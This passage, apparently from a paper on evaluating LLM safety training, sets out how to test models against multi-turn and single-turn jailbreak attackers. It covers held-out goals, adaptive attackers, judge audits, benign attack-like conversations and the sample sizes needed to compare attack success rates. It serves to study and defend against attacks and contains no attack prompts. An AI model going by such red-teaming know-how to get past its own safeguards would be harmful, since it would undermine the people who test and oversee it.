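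The test should use goals and attack methods that neither dataset contains, with an attacker that adapts to each finished model. A single-turn attacker should get as many replies from the target as the multi-turn one. Reporting success both on the final turn and on any turn would help separate how strong an attack is from how many attempts it gets. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model, since a judge may classify a 14-word refusal more accurately than a partial answer with a warning.

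The other half of the test consists of harmless conversations that begin like attacks, such as the one where the course instructor asks for a staff quiz. As with latent-risk pairs, people should rate how useful the answers are at every turn, without knowing which model wrote them.

The usual 200 goals are too few to detect small differences reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier statistical work that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. If the true ASRs were 30% and 25%, the measured difference with 200 goals per model would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, almost as large as the difference. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,250 goals per model, or fewer if both models were tested on the same goals. Several training runs with different seeds are also necessary, because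 adding test goals doesn't show how much the result varies between runs.
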